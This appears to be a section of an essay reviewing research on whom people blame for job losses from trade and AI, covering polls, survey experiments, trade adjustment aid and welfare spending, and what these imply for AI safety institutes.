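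Tens of thousands of people, many of them union members, protested at a WTO meeting in Seattle in 1999. The WTO survived, but it suffered more serious damage twenty years later, with hardly any public attention. The United States had been blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court for trade disputes, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. American officials had complained since before Trump took office, mostly that the judges had exceeded their authority. Anger over lost factory jobs may have made it easier to ignore the WTO's defenders, but officials did not give it as their reason.

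The EU's case is closer to misplaced blame. Chinese competition raised support for Leave, although the EU was not the source of that competition. In early 2016, the British government was resisting a European plan to allow higher duties on Chinese steel. A steelworker who voted Leave because of cheap Chinese steel was punishing an institution that might have protected him more than his own government wanted to.

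AI safety bodies should be less attractive targets than the WTO and the EU. The WTO exists largely to keep trade open, so people who lost work to imports had good reason to oppose it. A safety institute exists to find problems with AI, which gives opponents of the technology a reason to support it. The WTO and the EU can also rule against a national government, whereas the British institute and CAISI have mostly depended on the companies' cooperation. The AI Office is more exposed because it is part of the European Commission, so people who resent Brussels may resent it too.

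But the national institutes are much easier to dismantle than the WTO. The United States stopped the WTO from hearing appeals but could not close it, because it rests on a treaty with more than 160 members. A government can rename its own safety institute or cut its budget without asking any other country, and most voters might never notice, as with the Appellate Body.

### Can workers and safety bodies want the same thing?

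There is also a good case that fear for jobs will help the safety bodies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the full results of the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both.

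If 80% of people hold one view and 80% hold another, at least 60% must hold both, because at most 40% can lack one or the other. So most Americans want both things, and an institute that tests whether AI stays under control already offers one of them. People who fear for their jobs may not know or care which agency does the work, as long as someone restrains the companies.

However, respondents didn't have to choose between goals. They could call every goal very important, and most said the same about economic growth and the environment. So the poll can't show which goals they would give up if the budget covered only one. Respondents also had little confidence in the politicians who would have to act, with 39% saying that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

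One respondent, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people. Having both fears makes him a natural supporter of a safety institute, and nothing he said suggests hostility to one. But he also said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

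## Can information or compensation change whom people blame?

If voters blame the wrong people for a lost job, one remedy is to tell them what caused the loss. Another is to compensate them, so that they have less to be angry about. Researchers have tested both but have seldom asked people directly whom they blame.

Information about automation can change a worker's beliefs about his job, his policy views, or whom he blames, and each can change without the others. Suppose a truck driver reads that driverless trucks are likely to replace him. He may decide that his job is less safe than he thought, start to favor a tax on driverless trucks, or stop blaming Mexican drivers and blame the company that makes the software.

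### Telling people about the threat

In her three studies, Baobao Zhang tried the most direct correction by giving Americans evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs than immigration or trade. According to Ladreit, people who learned about the risk corrected their beliefs about the threat to American jobs but did not change their views on trade, immigration or redistribution. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes Zhang as writing that greater awareness also did not increase support for policies that prepare workers for new technology.

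Zhang told Axios that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Trump, and that some may have felt threatened by immigrants and foreign workers as groups. If so, facts about robots would not change their minds, because jobs were not their main concern. Her participants may also have thought tariffs would help regardless of what caused the job losses. And some may have changed whom they blamed without changing the policies they wanted.

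Zhang and Anil Menon later ran a similar test for AI, showing people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not noticeably change their support for government responses such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Information about people's own jobs had more effect in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022). They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About half the participants then saw the average answer that people in their own occupation had given in an earlier survey. A cook might learn that other cooks had said 48% on average, which would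 be bad news for a cook who had said 10% and good news for one who had said 90%.

Worse news made participants want a higher income tax and a larger basic income. A figure 50 to 100 points above a worker's own guess raised the preferred tax rate by 4 points and more than doubled the preferred basic income. Bad news also made workers more interested in joining a union, but not in retraining or changing occupation. It made them less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, which fits Granulo and colleagues' finding that people withdraw from politics when they expect AI to destroy jobs.

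These results may be compatible with Zhang's. If some people learn that their risk is higher than they thought and others learn that it is lower, their demands can move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Golin and Rauh avoided this by comparing people according to the gap between their own guess and the figure they saw. Their results concern taxes, benefits and unions, so they don't show that fear of automation makes anyone less hostile to trade or immigration, or that workers who want a union blame their employers.

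Raising the subject may also have some effect. All three political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested slightly increased support for redistribution, including the one that promised new jobs. Raising the subject can't fully explain Golin and Rauh's results, because the effects they found grew with the size of the gap.

People's policy views can also change without any increase in fear. In Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment, described earlier, participants who had used ChatGPT became more supportive of progressive social policy.

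### Reassurance and trade-offs

People who blame technology too much might need reassurance instead of a warning. In early 2019, Arntz and colleagues told some of their 5,147 American and German participants that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, and cited a study of several countries that found robots had caused no net job losses. This slightly reduced worry about economy-wide unemployment, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in a follow-up survey. Telling others that robots reduce the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers had little effect, probably because most people already believed something similar.

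The reassurance made people who were already optimistic about technology less supportive of government action, and those with neutral views somewhat more supportive. It did not change pessimists' policy views, even though their worry about unemployment had fallen the most. A government that used this kind of reassurance to reduce demand for restrictions might therefore mainly persuade people who weren't asking for them.

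The message's content is also questionable. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots did reduce employment in the United States, so the American participants got a one-sided picture. Using the same message about AI today would be even riskier, since nobody has shown that the evidence on robots applies to AI.

Magistro and colleagues came closer to measuring blame by asking whether a firm's decision to automate was fair. In their four-country experiment, described earlier, one group read only about the drawbacks of automation, as people often do in the news. A second group read in general terms that automation had both drawbacks and benefits. A third saw figures for a hypothetical firm, such as how much cheaper its product became, how many factory workers it cut and how many AI specialists it hired.

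The average fairness score was 3.23 among people who read only about costs. It was 0.45 points higher among those who read the general description and 0.14 points higher among those who saw figures. People evidently became more forgiving of the employer, but neither kind of information changed their support for any of eight government policies, including trade barriers, limits on immigration, retraining and a tax on automation.

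The vague description worked better than the figures. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who read it imagined larger gains for workers than the figures showed. An AI company that wants to avoid blame may therefore do better with a general promise of benefits than with an honest estimate of who will gain and lose.

The next step would be to tell people how much risk AI poses to their jobs and then ask whom they blame. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about their own risk. Its summary lists economic anxiety and policy support as outcomes, but not blame, and gives no results.

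### Do people blame the worker?

People may also blame displaced workers themselves, a possibility that most research on blame leaves out. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical worker who had been replaced by technology, a foreign worker or another American. Participants blamed the worker less if the replacement was technology or a foreign worker than if it was another American. The less they blamed the worker, the more they supported unemployment benefits.

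This is one of the few experiments in which the stated cause of a job loss changed blame itself. It suggests that blaming a machine or a foreigner can make people more generous to the person who lost the job. If so, correcting people who overestimate AI's role in job losses could make them less sympathetic to the workers affected.

*Automation versus openness* reports experiments in Spain in which workers who lost their jobs to automation did not seem more deserving of government transfers than those who lost them to globalization. This result and that of Werfel and colleagues can both be right, because Werfel and colleagues found their difference when they compared both machines and foreigners with a domestic rival.

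Graduates who lose jobs to AI may get less sympathy than factory workers did. In a survey of 3,916 Americans, Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) found that respondents were less willing to give welfare assistance to people with a university education. The study was not about AI, but many of the occupations most exposed to AI employ graduates.

### Aid for workers who lost jobs to trade

In 1962, the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered income support and free training to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Together with unemployment insurance, the original program paid up to 75% of a worker's previous wage for a year, and longer for people in training. Approval also gave workers information about blame, because it meant the government officially agreed that trade was responsible.

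The program reached few of the people it was meant for. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved no applications in the first six years. Approvals reached nearly 700,000 in 1980, then fell sharply after Congress and the Reagan administration cut back the program. It lapsed in 2022 and now serves only workers approved before then. Unions came to call it "burial insurance" because it paid workers a little after they lost jobs they would rather have kept.

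The best evidence that such aid affects votes comes from Yotam Margalit's 2011 article *Costly Jobs*. He found that voters punished the sitting president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than for jobs lost for other reasons. But between 2000 and 2004, the penalty was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid. If two counties each lost 1,000 jobs to imports, and the government approved 800 workers for aid in one and 200 in the other, George W. Bush would have tended to lose fewer votes in the first.

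The aid may not have caused the difference, because counties where many workers get help also differ in other ways. *Trade Competition and Worker Compensation* finds that when legislators speak or vote against Trade Adjustment Assistance, people in their districts become less likely to apply for it and receive it, especially in Republican districts. A county's politics may therefore have affected both how much aid its workers received and how the county voted.

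Margalit's result is also hard to reconcile with Autor and colleagues' finding that counties more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward the Republicans between 2000 and 2008, while Bush was president. Margalit counted jobs lost to foreign competition, while Autor and colleagues scored places by their mix of industries. Even so, the conflict makes it risky to rely on either result alone.

Even if TAA did protect Bush, it may not have changed whom people blamed. A laid-off furniture worker could still blame China, with an official letter supporting her view, and be less angry at a president who had paid for her training.

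TAA also influenced politicians. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) examined congressional votes on eleven trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. A one-standard-deviation increase in the aid that legislators could expect made them about 3 percentage points more likely to vote for an agreement. Compensation can thus help a disruptive policy pass by reassuring legislators, whether or not it satisfies the people who lose their jobs.

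Officials running a similar program for AI would have trouble deciding whom to help. They often couldn't tell whether AI had caused a layoff, and young applicants who weren't hired have no lost job to certify.

### Do generous welfare states reduce populist voting?

TAA was too small to show what generous compensation might do, but European countries spend far more. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich 2019) used 20 rounds of an international survey to test whether differences in countries' use of early retirement, public services and labor regulation affected how people voted. People exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, but also for the mainstream left.

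Compensation made little difference to these votes. Where spending and regulation mattered, they were associated with more populist voting among the affected groups, on both left and right. Governments may spend more where the damage is worse or the anger greater, so this does not necessarily mean that benefits make people angry. But it gives little support to the idea that a strong safety net prevents a populist backlash.

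One explanation is that automation takes away both income and status. In *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organization, summarizes Gingrich as arguing that material losses push voters to the left, while loss of status pushes them toward the populist right. Benefits can replace some of the lost income but do little to restore status.

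Benefits also go mostly to people who have lost their jobs, not to those who miss a promotion, so they do little for the routine workers in Kurer's study who still had jobs but feared social decline.

### What a salary does not replace

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tried to measure how much people value their work apart from the pay. In June and July 2026, he surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, Denmark, India and the United States. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

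His theory begins with the payment that would make someone indifferent between keeping a job and leaving it:

required payment = salary + (value of the job's other rewards − value of what the person would do instead)

Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 a year and values the purpose and company she gets from work at $10,000 a year more than the free time she would gain by leaving. She would need $60,000 a year to leave willingly. If a machine replaced her and the government paid her full salary, she would still feel $10,000 a year worse off, and she would have a reason to be angry at whoever she thought was responsible.

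To estimate such amounts, Jacobs asked 7,106 people with jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income. The offers started at 60% of their salary and rose in steps to 120%, with health care and other benefits included. About three-quarters said they would quit for their full salary or less, but 20% said they would not quit even for 120%.

So most people said they would take the money, and just over half would do so for 80% of their salary or less. By their own account, cash could more than make up for losing their job. The nurse's problem seems to affect a minority, though a fifth of the workforce is more than enough to matter in an election. The minority was 16 to 18% in the three Western countries and 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly urban graduates.

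Jacobs also asked people what they valued about their jobs, and classed 33% as motivated mainly by the work itself, 26% by pay and benefits, 23% by community and 17% by status. The four groups were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between office and manual work. These figures probably understate the importance of pay, because nearly a third of the people he classified gave their top score to more than one motive, and his rule for breaking ties generally favored the less common one. For example, someone who called both pay and a sense of purpose very important would count as motivated by purpose.

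People who valued the work itself asked for the most money, as the theory predicts, with a median price of 90% of salary, compared with 80% for people motivated by pay. But those motivated by status had the lowest median price, at 70%. More than half of them said that, if they could no longer do their job but had a guaranteed income, they would start a business, look for another job or do something similar. This complicates the claim that money can't make up for lost status, since some people would apparently use it to seek status elsewhere.

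The offers covered only quitting, though, which is very different from being replaced. A manager whose employer replaces her with software may feel humiliated even with the same guaranteed income, because she can't tell her friends that she chose to leave. Jacobs asked how people who could no longer do their job would spend their time, but not how much money would make up for the loss. The answers were also hypothetical, and people may misjudge how much they would miss their colleagues after a year at home. No government has offered displaced workers anything close to 80% of their salary indefinitely.

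Jacobs comes closest to measuring blame in his political results. In Britain, people who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to think the system was rigged for the rich and powerful. The link was stronger among people who valued work for reasons other than pay. But people motivated by pay had the bleakest view of AI's political effects overall, so money might still reduce much of the discontent. These are correlations, and Jacobs did not test whether giving people an income would make them less likely to think the system was rigged.

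### Which measures have changed blame?

The table separates effects on blame from effects on votes and policy views. The first row refers to the GM experiment described earlier.

| Measure | Effect on blame | Other effects | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why a firm cut jobs | Changed how people divided blame between the firm and the government | Small changes in views on trade | No |
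| Saying who or what replaced a worker | Changed how much people faulted the worker | More support for benefits when people faulted the worker less | No; technology in general |
| Describing automation's benefits as well as its costs | Not measured, but people judged the firm's decision fairer | No change in policy views | No; a hypothetical firm's new computer technology |
| Telling people about the risk to jobs | Not measured | Mixed effects on redistribution; no change in views on trade or immigration | Partly |
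| Aid for workers displaced by trade | Not measured | Smaller losses for the president, though aid may not be the cause | No |
| Welfare spending and labor regulation | Not measured | Little or no reduction in populist voting | No |
| Guaranteed income | Not measured | Most workers say they would quit for their full salary or less | Only as a hypothetical offer |

Only explanations have clearly changed whom people blame, and the GM experiment suggests they can do so even when they are inaccurate. A statistics agency could use an explanation to correct a mistaken belief about AI, but a company could just as easily use one to excuse its layoffs.

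Compensation might at best make blame less damaging, by giving people less reason to act on it. Nobody has tested this on workers who lost their jobs to AI, and political parties so rarely propose compensation for them that researchers may have to wait some time for a program to study.
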